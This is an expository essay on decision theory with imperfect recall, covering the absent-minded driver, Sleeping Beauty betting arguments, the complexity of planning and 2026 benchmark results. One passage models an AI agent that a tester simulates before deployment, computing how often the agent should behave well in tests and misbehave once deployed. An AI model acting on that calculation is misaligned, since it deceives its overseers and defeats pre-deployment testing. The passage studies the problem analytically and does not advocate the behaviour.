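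Piccione and Rubinstein cite the economists Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman for arguments that a strategy other than the best plan can be reasonable. Lipman describes the approach that leads to p = 4/9. The average payoff per trip under that rule is about 11% lower than under the best plan, so a defence of it has to rest on a view about what the driver can change from where he is, not on his average earnings.

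The guarantee that the best plan is stable assumes that each decision point belongs to exactly one information set. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes this assumption and constructs a problem in which the best plan is not stable. He also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

A case that Piccione and Rubinstein mention but do not analyse shows how stability can fail. Suppose the driver recognises the first intersection when he is there, but at the second he cannot tell which one he has reached and fails to infer it from his uncertainty. His best plan is to continue when he is sure and exit when he is unsure, which always takes him home. But when he is unsure, he gives probability 1/2 to each intersection. Exiting then seems worth 2, while continuing seems worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5, so he wants to continue.

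### Changing the beliefs to fit the plan

With plain forgetting, frequency beliefs are enough to make a causal agent accept the best plan. Cooper and colleagues look for beliefs that do the same when other parts of the world behave somewhat like the agent without being copies of it.

In the class of problems that Cooper and colleagues study, a problem moves from state to state until it reaches a final one, which determines the agent's payoff. At each earlier state, the one who acts may be the agent, a copy of it, a predictor or a person who thinks in a similar way. Cooper and colleagues call all of these dependants, because the probabilities of their actions depend on the agent's policy. The agent has the same policy at every state, just as the driver has one p. The best plan is the policy with the highest expected payoff when the agent treats its choice as evidence about what all the dependants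 will do. If every dependant follows the agent's own policy, the problem involves only forgetting.

They assume that the process is certain to end, that a small change in the agent's policy never makes a dependant's probabilities jump, and that each dependant makes a fresh, independent draw every time it acts. Their results depend on how smooth the link between the policies is:

- If a dependant's probabilities are polynomials in the agent's, with no negative coefficients, the agent can treat the dependant as something that runs simulations of it and reacts to their actions. Frequency beliefs over the real agent and the simulations then permit the best plan.
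- If the link is merely continuous, such models can approximate it as closely as desired. Some sequence of plans that pass the causal test in the approximate problems approaches the set of best plans in the original.
- If the link has a well-defined slope everywhere, a rule called generalised generalised thirding permits the best plan directly. It weights each state by the expected number of visits, as frequency beliefs do, and also by a number for the dependant that acts there.

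The second version of the Dorothea example, in which her twin Theodora decides twice, shows how the last rule works. If Theodora cooperates both times, Dorothea gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Otherwise she gets 0 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. A drug makes Dorothea act at random one time in five, so if she means to cooperate with probability p, she does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both wakings with this same probability, which means cooperating on each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). This square root is not a polynomial in p, so no exact simulation model exists. Dorothea's expected payoff is 2.1 + 0.8p, which increases with p, so her best plan is always to cooperate.

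Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea's own state a weight of 0.8 and each of Theodora's wakings a weight of 2. Dorothea then assigns probability 0.8/4.8, or 1/6, to being herself and 5/6 to being at one of Theodora's wakings. If she is herself, cooperating costs her 2. If she is at one of Theodora's wakings, cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates both times by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. Cooperating is therefore better by

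5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

But other weights work equally well. In their calculation with local simulations, all the weights are 1, so Dorothea gives probability 1/3 to being herself. The effect assigned to each action also changes. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1.6 if she is herself and raises it by 1.2 if she is at one of Theodora's wakings, so the advantage is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6 = 4/15. Multiplying each advantage by its total weight gives 4.8 × 1/6 = 0.8 and 3 × 4/15 = 0.8, the slope of her expected payoff. The slope fixes only the product of a dependant's weight and the effect of an action there, so Dorothea can divide that product between the two in infinitely many ways, and the method gives her no reason to believe 1/6 instead of 1/3. These probabilities look more like a way of writing the slope of the best-plan calculation in causal terms than like estimates of where she is.

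They also do not help her choose among stable plans. In the first version of the example, where Dorothea models Theodora as following a majority of simulations, three policies pass the causal test: cooperating with probability 0, about 0.36 or about 0.88. Their expected payoffs are about 2.08, 1.68 and 2.19, so the test accepts both the best and worst available policies.

The results do not extend to problems where the link between policies is discontinuous, because in some of those problems no reasonable theory of location beliefs always makes the best plan acceptable to a causal agent. Cooper and colleagues require these beliefs to be independent of the payoffs, and a variant of Newcomb's problem shows why that requirement matters. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if the agent's probability of taking it alone is at least 1/2, and leaves it empty otherwise. The best plan is to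 take it alone with probability exactly 1/2, which ensures that the opaque box is full and adds $500 on average from the transparent one.

A causal agent accepts a mixture of two actions only if both are worth the same. Let q be its probability of being inside the prediction, where taking one box fills the opaque box and taking both leaves it empty. Then q must be 1/1,001 if the filled box holds $1,000,000, and 2/7 if it holds $2,500. The best plan and the order in which everyone acts are the same in both cases, so a belief that doesn't depend on the payoffs cannot have both values. If the action has a smaller effect inside the prediction, the two values change but remain unequal.

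Cooper and colleagues also show that they need the assumption of independent draws. Suppose the driver's random device always gives the same result at both intersections. He then either exits at the first or reaches the motel, so his expected payoff is p and his best plan is always to continue. Under that plan, he passes both intersections on every trip. But if he gives any positive probability to being at the second, a large enough payoff for reaching home will make him want to exit. This is the original paradox of the driver without a random device, and he can avoid it for every payoff only by being certain that he is at the first intersection.

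## What bets show about a forgetful agent

If the driver's belief at an intersection is mistaken, someone might make money from it by offering bets. Philosophers test beliefs with Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose it money however things turn out. The agent could work out the loss in advance from the terms of the bets, so the fault must lie in how its beliefs fit together or in how it acts on them.

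Bets at different times test how an agent revises its beliefs. Suppose an agent with a good memory gives an event probability 1/4 today and knows that tomorrow it will give the event probability 1/3. Today it values a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens at $25, so it will sell one for $26. Tomorrow it will buy an identical ticket for $33. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses $7 whether or not the event happens. In ordinary problems, as Milano and Perea recall, an agent avoids all such losses if and only if it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

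Forgetting complicates the test because the agent cannot tell a new offer from a repeated one. The number of bets it makes may also depend on the outcome it is betting on.

### Tickets for the forgetful passenger

The passenger described by Aumann and colleagues changes his mind in this way, since his probability of reaching the end of the highway rises from 1/4 at the start to 1/3 at an intersection. Suppose he sells one ticket for $26 at the start and buys one for $33 at every intersection.

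| Where the car goes | Probability | Ticket sold at the start | Tickets bought on the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | +$26 | −$33 | −$7 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | +$26 | −$66 | −$40 |
| End of the highway | 1/4 | −$74 | +$134 | +$60 |

He faces no sure loss, and he gains $1.50 on average. The tickets don't cancel out because he buys two of them whenever the car gets past the first exit, and they can pay out only then.

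To take $7 from him every time, a bookmaker would have to offer the second ticket only at the first intersection, which requires information the passenger lacks. If the passenger knew of this policy, he could infer from the offer where he was, his probability would return to 1/4, and he would refuse. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore proposed that a fair bookmaker must be able to go through the experiment with the agent, sleeping and forgetting as the agent does. As Conitzer reports, Hitchcock also pointed out that the bet is still unfair if the bookmaker is ignorant but someone else blocks the offer at the second visit, because the whole process of making offers must use only what the agent knows.

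At Aumann and his colleagues' price of $30, the passenger refuses a ticket at the start, where it is worth $25, but gains an average of $5 a trip by buying at every intersection. At the first intersection the ticket is still worth $25, so he loses $5. At the second it is worth $50, so he gains $20, and he gets that far half the time. Since he can't tell the intersections apart, he must buy at both or at neither, and buying at both is worth −$5 + ½ × $20 = $5.

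He can plan all of this at the start, so he never reverses a decision on the road. The two offers differ because buying at the start gives him one ticket on every trip, while the rule "buy at an intersection" gives him an extra ticket on the trips that might win.

### A bet that tests belief and control together

Piccione and Rubinstein use a bet to show that trip-weighted beliefs can cost an agent money. In their Example 5, the counterpart of the Sleeping Beauty problem, the agent visits an information set once on the short branch and twice on the equally likely long branch. At every visit, someone offers the agent a bet that wins $1.10 on the short branch and loses $1 on the long one.

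An agent with trip-weighted beliefs gives each branch probability 1/2. With one-point control, it counts only the present bet, which appears to be worth

½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = $0.05.

It therefore accepts every time. But on the long branch it accepts twice, so its average result is

½ × 1.10 − ½ × 2 = −$0.45.

Piccione and Rubinstein call this a sort of "money pump". It is not a Dutch book, because the agent still wins $1.10 half the time.

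The same agent with all-visits control would refuse the bet. It would assume that accepting now means accepting at both visits on the long branch, so it would value the bet at −$0.45. An agent with frequency beliefs and one-point control would also refuse, because it assigns the short branch a probability of only 1/3 and values the bet at −$0.30.

We can compare the combinations by keeping the loss at $1 per visit on the long branch and varying the prize on the short one. Judged from the outset, the bet is worth taking if the prize is more than $2.

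| Beliefs | Control | Accepts if the prize is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | One-point | $2 |
| Trip-weighted | One-point | $1 |
| Frequency | All-visits | $4 |
| Trip-weighted | All-visits | $2 |

Frequency beliefs with all-visits control lead to the opposite mistake. Such an agent turns down the bet when the prize is $3, although taking it would earn $0.50 a trip on average. It would also take the other side, losing $3 on the short branch and winning $1 at each visit on the long one. So the bet shows only that trip-weighted beliefs lead to bad choices when combined with one-point control, not that they are wrong by themselves.

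### From an average loss to a certain one

Adding a bet at the start makes the loss certain. Hitchcock published an argument of this kind against halfers in 2004. Conitzer's lecture slides give a version in which the repeated bet is Piccione and Rubinstein's with the stakes multiplied by ten. On Sunday, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 13 on tails and loses 12 on heads. At each awakening, she may take a bet that wins 11 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A causal halfer accepts every bet, so she ends with 11 − 12 = −1 if the coin lands heads and 13 − 20 = −7 if it lands tails. The bookmaker needs no knowledge that Beauty lacks, because he can sleep and forget along with her.

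An evidential halfer values the bet on waking at ½ × 11 − ½ × 20 = −4.5 and refuses it. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out this escape in 2008. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving in the same way, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for Beauty's problem.

Other philosophers have suggested that in such cases an agent's beliefs and its betting odds can differ. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, a blog post, rejects that suggestion but agrees that a halfer's vulnerability to Dutch books does not show that she is irrational. The table above supports the suggestion, at least if betting odds are the odds at which an agent accepts a repeated offer. In it, the causal thirder and the evidential halfer both require a prize of more than $2, although they disagree about how likely the short branch is.

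Draper and Pust also found a way to test halfers without repeating a bet, by telling Beauty that it is Monday before offering it. Lewis's halfer then raises her probability for heads to 2/3. Suppose that on Sunday she takes a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 14 on heads, and on Monday one that wins 9 on heads and loses 16 on tails. She expects to gain from each bet, but together they lose 5 on heads and 1 on tails. Monday comes once whichever way the coin lands, so causal and evidential halfers both lose. Double halfers keep heads at 1/2, so they refuse the Monday bet and avoid the guaranteed loss.

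### Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential agents

Rachael Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer drops this assumption by waking her in coloured rooms. She wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember Monday. One fair coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second fair coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The colour of her room is Beauty's only clue to the day.

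The bookmaker offers two bets:

- Bet 1, on Sunday, costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey".
- Bet 2, at every awakening in a white or black room, costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

| Monday, Tuesday | Probability | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White, black | 1/4 | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
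| Black, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Anyone who accepts every offer loses 2. Bet 1 looks good to everybody on Sunday because its expected value is ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = 1. Causal and evidential agents differ on Bet 2.

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. That rules out the last row and leaves three equally likely possibilities. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because each of the three contains two awakenings, exactly one of them in a white room. Her probability for "opposite" is therefore 2/3. A causal Beauty expects Bet 2 to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than its price of 24, so she refuses it.

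An evidential Beauty also considers the black room. Nothing about the bets or her situation distinguishes white from black, so if she accepts here, she would presumably accept there too. She calculates that accepting is worth

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

She therefore accepts in white rooms, and by the same reasoning in black ones, and loses 2 for certain.

Her mistake is to count only the black rooms paired with a white room, where accepting gains money. Accepting in a black room paired with a grey room loses money, but she leaves that case out because she can rule it out when she is in a white room. The driver who passed a red and a blue sign made the same error when he treated his choice at one colour as settling his choice at the other.

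This argument depends on a connection between Beauty's choices in the two colours of room. The simplest defence is to deny the connection, as Tewolde and colleagues do in their definition of evidential choice. Conitzer agrees that this blocks the Dutch book but finds it unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of some relevant difference between the two sides. He also notes that the book need only work in some version of the story. For example, the experimenters could tell Beauty that a brain scan has shown that the room's colour doesn't influence her decisions.

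The connection between her choices in the two rooms needn't be perfect, either. Let k be the amount by which accepting in a white room raises her probability of accepting in a black one. The present bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and the evidence about her choice in the other room adds 2/3 × 9 × k = 6k, so she accepts whenever k is more than 1/3.

Another defence takes the connection more seriously: if she will make the same choice in white and black rooms, she could treat the two choices as one decision and set the colour aside when she evaluates it. "Grey" and "opposite" then have probability 1/2 each, and accepting is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she refuses. This avoids the loss, but only because she ignores evidence she has and in effect judges the rule as she would on Sunday.

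Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. Two Beauties who think alike, one for white rooms and one for black, share a bank account and cannot communicate. They may wake at the same time, each with her own bookmaker. If both are evidential decision theorists, they are certain to lose 2 from the account on the same bets. He is more cautious about calling this irrational, because rational people can do badly together, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But these two want exactly the same thing, unlike the people in the usual examples. He doesn't think the argument extends to cases where a choice is evidence about something other than a similar decision, such as a brain lesion or a predictor's forecast.

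### Why payoffs can mislead about beliefs

The payoff of a simple bet doesn't depend on the agent's other choices. When it does depend on them, an agent may do badly for reasons unrelated to its beliefs. Conitzer shows this with a game in which Beauty wakes on three days, presses Left or Right each day, and remembers nothing from one day to the next. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times.

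It is undisputed that she should assign probability 1/3 to each day. Suppose she is a causal decision theorist and assumes that she makes the same choice on both other days. Pressing Right today then raises her payoff from $200 to $300 if she presses Left on the other days, and from nothing to $100 if she presses Right on them. So she presses Right every day and receives $100, although pressing Left every day would have earned her $200.

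Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads Beauty plays the same game, and on tails she wakes three times and earns $100 for each Left. With the correct belief she still presses Right and averages $99. If she believed that tails had a probability of 99%, she would press Left and average $201, but the higher earnings would not make that belief correct.

His result that causal thirders always do best therefore covers only additive games, where choices don't interact. Bets on where the driver's trip will end are additive as long as the driver's rule for driving stays fixed. But the driver's choices at the intersections do interact, because the value of continuing at the first depends on what he does at the second, and he never reaches the second if he exits at the first.

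### Milano and Perea's argument for 0.53

Milano and Perea claim that continuing with probability 0.53 is the only choice that protects the driver from a "Dutch strategy", their term for a Dutch book whose bets come at different times. Milano had already argued in *Bayesian Beauty* that thirders are immune to such books.

Their model divides the night into two equally likely periods, as Piccione and Rubinstein do in their conditioning argument for frequency beliefs. The model has six states, one for each destination in each period.

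| Destination | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Motel | p²/2 | p²/2 |
| Home | p(1 − p)/2 | p(1 − p)/2 |
| Disastrous area | (1 − p)/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

At an intersection, the driver can rule out the state in the bottom right corner, which again gives him frequency beliefs. Milano and Perea therefore hold that he learns something on the road. His probability of ending up safe, at home or at the motel, rises from p to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of safety.

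The bets they allow concern only whether he ends up safe:

| | Safe | Disastrous area |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1, once in the bar | a | b |
| Bet 2, at every intersection | c | d |
| Total | a + 2c | b + d |

The amounts may be negative. A safe trip passes two intersections, so c counts twice. The bets form a Dutch strategy if both totals are negative and the driver accepts each bet when it is offered. Milano and Perea prove that, for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, no such strategy exists if and only if the driver doubles his odds of safety at an intersection.

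One direction of the proof is short. If he accepts Bet 1, then pa + (1 − p)b is positive. If he accepts Bet 2 with doubled odds, then 2pc + (1 − p)d is positive. Adding these gives

p(a + 2c) + (1 − p)(b + d) > 0,

so the two totals cannot both be negative.

For the other direction, they construct a winning set of bets against any driver who updates differently. Suppose p = 2/3 and the driver has trip-weighted beliefs, so his probability of safety stays at 2/3 on the road. He will accept Bet 1, which wins 1.5 if he is safe and loses 2.5 if he is not, and Bet 2, which loses 1 if he is safe and wins 2.2 if he is not. He makes Bet 2 twice if he is safe but only once if he is not, so he loses 0.5 in total if he is safe and 0.3 otherwise.

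The theorem is correct, but it concerns how the driver should change his beliefs, not which probability p of continuing he should choose. The proof works for every p between 0 and 1. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and raises his probability of safety from 2/3 to 4/5 is as well protected against a Dutch strategy as one who continues with probability 0.53. Milano and Perea say that committing to the best plan would expose him to one, but this does not follow if he has frequency beliefs.

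They reach 0.53 by adding a step in which the driver chooses the rule with the highest expected payoff given his updated beliefs. That step assumes that p is the same at both intersections, which is all-visits control. But he evaluates Bet 2 using one-point control, counting only the present bet because, as they put it, he has "no immediate control" over his betting at the other time. If he also used one-point control when driving, frequency beliefs would lead him to 2/3.

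If he instead applied all-visits control to his bets, 0.53 would no longer protect him. At that p his probability of safety is about 0.53 in the bar and 0.69 at an intersection. Offer him these bets:

- Bet 1 loses 2.2 if he is safe and wins 2.8 if he is not. In the bar it is worth about 0.16 to him.
- Bet 2 wins 1 if he is safe and loses 3 if he is not. Since he expects to accept it at both intersections of a safe trip, he values it at 0.69 × 2 − 0.31 × 3, or about 0.45.

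He accepts both and loses 0.2 wherever the trip ends.

Milano and Perea do not dispute that 2/3 is best in the bar, and they think the driver should choose it there if he could not change it later. But they deny that he can rationally commit to it, because he would regret the commitment at an intersection. They also deny that he should plan on 0.53 while in the bar. Under a principle called Reflection, an agent should adopt now the beliefs it expects to hold later. Milano and Perea reply that the principle fails when the agent will not recognise the later time when it comes, as the driver does not recognise the first intersection.

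This explains well why the driver's beliefs may change predictably without any fault in his reasoning, and the passenger's beliefs also change this way. But the passenger's new belief leads him to buy tickets that earn him money on average, while the driver's move to 0.53 lowers his average payoff from 1.33 to 1.28 a trip. No Dutch book on a single trip would reveal this loss, because a driver who uses 0.53 still sometimes gets home and receives 4. Over many trips, he earns about 4% less than a driver who keeps to 2/3.

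## How hard it is to compute a good plan

The driver finds his best plan by setting one derivative to zero. An agent with many information sets and actions may have no practical way to find its best plan, even if it knows the whole decision tree and has plenty of time before it starts. The difficulty depends on whether the agent needs the best plan or only one that passes the evidential or the causal test.

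### Planning as maximising a polynomial

To calculate a plan's expected payoff, the agent multiplies together the probabilities of the choices along each path and the payoff at its end, then adds up the results for all paths. The expected payoff is therefore a polynomial in the plan's probabilities. The driver's 4p − 3p² is a very small example.

The higher powers, such as the driver's p², come from absentmindedness. With seventeen intersections, his expected payoff could contain p¹⁷. Without absentmindedness, the polynomial still contains products of probabilities from different information sets, such as xz in the match-nature game. An agent with full memory has such products too, but it can work backwards from the last step instead of maximising the whole polynomial at once.

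Any polynomial in such probabilities can also be turned into a decision problem. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, illustrate this with 2x²y − 3xyz, where x, y and z are the agent's probabilities of going on at information sets X, Y and Z. Chance picks one of two branches with equal probability. On one, the agent visits X twice and Y once, and receives 4 if it goes on every time. On the other, it visits X, Y and Z once each, and loses 6 if it goes on every time. It receives 0 if it stops at any point. The expected payoff is ½ × 4x²y − ½ × 6xyz, which equals the original polynomial. Planning with imperfect recall is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials over probabilities in general.

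### Why the best plan is hard to find

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A fast algorithm can find the best plan for an agent with full memory. If the agent forgets, finding the best plan is hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be nearly as good. Stable plans are easier to find, as long as the agent can tolerate a small error.

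In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether any plan has an expected payoff of at least a given number t. This holds even without absentmindedness, in trees only three moves deep with three actions at each information set. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would provide fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly given the evidence. Most researchers think it is impossible to solve all of these problems quickly.

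Absentmindedness alone is also enough. Suppose the driver can choose among n lanes at each of two identical-looking intersections, and his payoff u(i, j) depends on the lanes he takes. If he takes lane i with probability xᵢ, his expected payoff is

Σᵢ Σⱼ u(i, j) xᵢ xⱼ.

Tewolde and colleagues proved in 2024 that problems like this one are NP-hard, even though they have no chance moves and only one information set, which no path visits more than twice. The difficulty comes from the number of lanes. If the total number of actions stays fixed, their algorithm is fast however often a path returns to the same information set. A driver with two actions can therefore plan efficiently even for a very long highway.

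Finding a nearly optimal plan is also hard. For any fixed ε below one eighth of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems in which some plan is worth at least t from problems in which every plan is worth at most t − ε. If a fast algorithm could always find a plan that falls short of the best by at most a tenth of that range, every problem in NP could be solved quickly.

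The best probability may also be irrational. Suppose a road has three intersections whose exits pay 0, 1 and 1, the end of the highway pays 0, and the agent continues with probability p at each intersection. The expected payoff is p − p³, which is highest at p = 1/√3, so no finite decimal gives the best plan exactly. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* proved that deciding exactly whether any plan has an expected payoff of at least t is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class of problems that reduce to this one, written ∃ℝ, contains NP and is probably larger.

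Tewolde and colleagues show that their hardness results also hold without chance moves, by using forgetting to replace chance moves. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right twice at the same information set. Left then right starts one game, right then left starts another, and two matching choices pay 0. If the games are worth g and g′, both positive, an agent that chooses left with probability q expects q(1 − q)(g + g′). The best q is 1/2 whatever the values of g and g′, so the two games start equally often, as they would after a fair coin toss.

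### Stable plans as an easier target

A stable plan satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum, so the agent can look for one by gradient ascent. It starts with any plan and repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions with the highest slopes. If it accepts an error of ε, the running time grows like a power of 1/ε. This is fast for moderate precision, but each further decimal place multiplies the running time by a roughly constant factor.

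Finding a stable plan to many decimal places is complete for a class called CLS, which means that it is among the hardest problems in the class. CLS covers searches that follow a continuous path of improvements, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for all of them. They are probably still easier than NP-hard problems. The 2023 result that placed the search in CLS required a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. Tewolde and colleagues needed this limit because they measured gains from the agent's position at the information set. If an agent reaches a set once in a million trips, a gain of 1 there adds only a millionth to the plan's value, so a tiny error in the plan's value can correspond to a large error at the set. The 2024 paper measures gains from the start of the agent's trip, so it does not need the limit.

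The evidential test is more demanding. An agent can check whether a plan is stable by comparing single actions, but the evidential test requires it to maximise a polynomial over all mixtures at each information set. It can search for a plan that passes by replacing the rule at one information set with the best or nearly best rule given the others, then doing the same at the next. Each replacement raises the plan's value, so the search eventually stops. With a fixed number of actions per set, the search is fast at moderate precision. At high precision, the search problem is complete for PLS, a class of step-by-step improvement problems that contains CLS. Without that limit on actions, even one step can be hard. The driver with n lanes has only one information set, so only a best plan passes his evidential test.

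| What a single agent looks for | Moderate precision | High precision | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan (deciding whether a target value is possible) | NP-complete | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Plan that passes the evidential test | Fast if the number of actions per set is fixed | PLS-complete if the number of actions per set is fixed | No known result |
| Stable plan | Fast | CLS-complete | No known result |

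Tewolde and colleagues ask whether these results make causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. The results give such agents a reason to look for stable plans, but a stable plan may be far from the best, and it is NP-hard to decide whether any stable plan reaches a given value. An agent can also look for a stable plan while still at the bar, by repeatedly making small changes that increase V, without having any belief about where it is or accepting causal decision theory. This takes less computation than finding the best plan because the agent settles for one that no small change improves.

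### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Hardness results concern the worst cases, so they leave open how well algorithms do on typical problems. Tewolde and colleagues tested this on 61 problems, with trees ranging from fewer than a hundred points to 23 million. The problems belong to three families:

- In simulation problems, a tester runs an AI agent in simulations that it cannot distinguish from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well in all of them.
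- In detection problems, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable people, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it has found but must forget whom it has rejected. On a grid, this resembles a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss.
- In random problems, the researchers generate the tree and its information sets by chance and draw the payoffs from between 0 and 1.

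One of their small simulation examples resembles the driver's problem. The agent receives 10 for misbehaving after deployment, 1 for behaving well, and 0 if it fails a test. The tester simulates it with probability 4/5, up to two times. If the tester decides on each simulation separately, an agent that behaves well with probability g expects

(1/5 + 4g/25 + 16g²/25)(10 − 9g).

This is highest at g ≈ 0.55, where it is about 2.43. But always misbehaving, which is worth only 2, is also stable because the slope at g = 0 is negative.

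The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, with three gradient methods and four versions of regret matching. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action. At each step, it adds the action's slope minus the average slope under the current plan. By the relation between slopes and one-point control, this difference equals the expected number of visits times what a causal agent with frequency beliefs would gain by taking that action at one visit. The next plan chooses among actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. A version called RM+ also resets negative totals to zero.

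For the driver at p = 1/2, continuing has a slope of 3 and exiting has a slope of 2, so the average is 2.5. Only continuing is above the average, so only its total is positive, and RM+ jumps to p = 1. There exiting has the higher slope, and the method moves back to p = 0.2. The next two values are about 0.656 and 0.664, already close to the best plan. Unlike gradient methods, regret matching doesn't need someone to tune its step size.

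Each method had four hours per problem, or twelve hours for three of the largest problems. The researchers ran every method except Gurobi from 12 random starting plans and reported the median. They also gave the gradient methods an advantage by reporting only the results from their best settings, which for AMSGrad were chosen from 27 combinations.

| Method | Share of problems finished | Share on which it matched or beat every other method's payoff |
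|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Ordinary gradient method | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished only on small problems. On a simulation problem with 34,000 points, it took an hour and 42 minutes, while RM+ found an equally good plan in under three seconds. The paper reports that regret matching often beats gradient methods by orders of magnitude. In its table of selected results, however, RM+ was at most about nine times as fast as the ordinary gradient method where both finished, and it was slower on two small problems. Its lead is larger on problems that the gradient method could not finish in time, but the table doesn't show how much larger.

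On the simulation problems that Gurobi solved, the other methods found stable plans as good as the best. They did less well on the random problems. On one with about 7,000 points, the best plan was worth 0.53, and the other methods typically found plans worth about 0.50. On another with 24,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time but had already found a plan worth 0.72, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the others. The other methods' figures are medians of 12 runs, so keeping the best run might give a better result. For the largest problems, nobody knows the value of the best plan, so the methods can only be compared with each other.

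Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which the methods do very badly. One version has the expected payoff

10x²⁰ − 2x¹⁰ + 0.1.

The best plan is x = 1, which is worth 8.1. But from any starting point between 0 and about 0.79, following the slope leads to x = 0, a stable plan worth 0.1. In another example, the expected payoff is 16x²(1 − x)² and the best plan is x = 1/2. Unless regret matching starts exactly there, its large first step takes it to 0 or 1, where it stays because the payoff and its slope are both 0.

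### When other players are involved

A single agent always has a best plan, even if it is hard to find. With several players, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, and a game can lack one when players forget. Philipp Wichardt published an example in 2008, which Tewolde and colleagues adapt into a penalty shoot-out with a forgetful shooter. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. She receives 3 if her two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way, and −1 otherwise. The goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of hers.

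If the goalkeeper favours one side, the shooter should choose the other side both times, and he should then switch to that side. If he favours neither, she does best by choosing the same side both times, for an expected payoff of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1, but he should then always dive to that side. If she instead tosses a coin at each choice, her two choices match only half the time, so her expected payoff falls to 0 and she would prefer to pick one side. Therefore, no pair of behavioural strategies is an equilibrium.

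Deciding whether such a game has a Nash equilibrium is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class of problems in which even checking a proposed answer may require solving an NP-hard problem. This makes it harder than any problem in NP, unless NP and Σ₂ᴾ are the same class, and most researchers believe they are different. Deciding whether any set of strategies passes the evidential test for every player is also Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Some set of strategies always passes the causal test, so the problem is to find one. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this is complete for PPAD, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game where each player chooses once.

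Lambert and colleagues build their replacement for Nash equilibrium on that guarantee. They define four kinds of equilibrium, from weaker to stricter, in which each player controls only her present action. Every finite game has all four, and with perfect recall they coincide with the standard concepts. Their main example adds a policeman to the driver's road. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway, and a camera guarantees that the driver is caught at the second exit. She receives 1 if she escapes and 0 if not. If he waits at the first exit with probability q, her expected payoff is

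p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upwards in p, so she never gains by randomising, but without randomising the two players keep changing their choices in response to each other. Under one-point control, p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45 form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing a single action. She escapes 38% of the time in this equilibrium, but would escape 55% of the time against the same policeman if she always took the first exit. The equilibrium exists only because one-point control excludes that option, which requires her to change her rule at both intersections. Lambert and colleagues accept that their concepts are less relevant when players have more control over their future actions.

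Halpern and Pass let a player toss a coin before the game to choose among behavioural strategies and then commit to the one selected. The shooter can use the coin to pick a side and stick to it, which restores the equilibrium. A lone driver gains nothing from the coin, because it only averages the payoffs of plans he could already follow.

They mainly aim to define a sequential equilibrium for forgetful players. Such an equilibrium requires good play even in situations it never reaches, so it doesn't depend on empty threats. They judge strategies from before the game, and acknowledge that this departs from the usual idea that players reconsider at every information set. Tewolde and colleagues object to tossing a coin beforehand, because acting on the result requires remembering it. Whether the objection applies depends on what the player forgets. A shooter may forget her first choice but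 still remember the side she settled on before the game, whereas two players who cannot communicate would need to see the same coin.

### Where such agents occur

Designers make poker programs forget in order to save memory. The full game is too large to analyse, so they merge situations and let the program discard unimportant details of earlier play, which leaves room for finer distinctions about the present hand. Tewolde and colleagues describe this technique as a key part of the first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em. Designers can choose kinds of forgetting that keep the calculation manageable, then judge the resulting strategy by how well it plays the full game.

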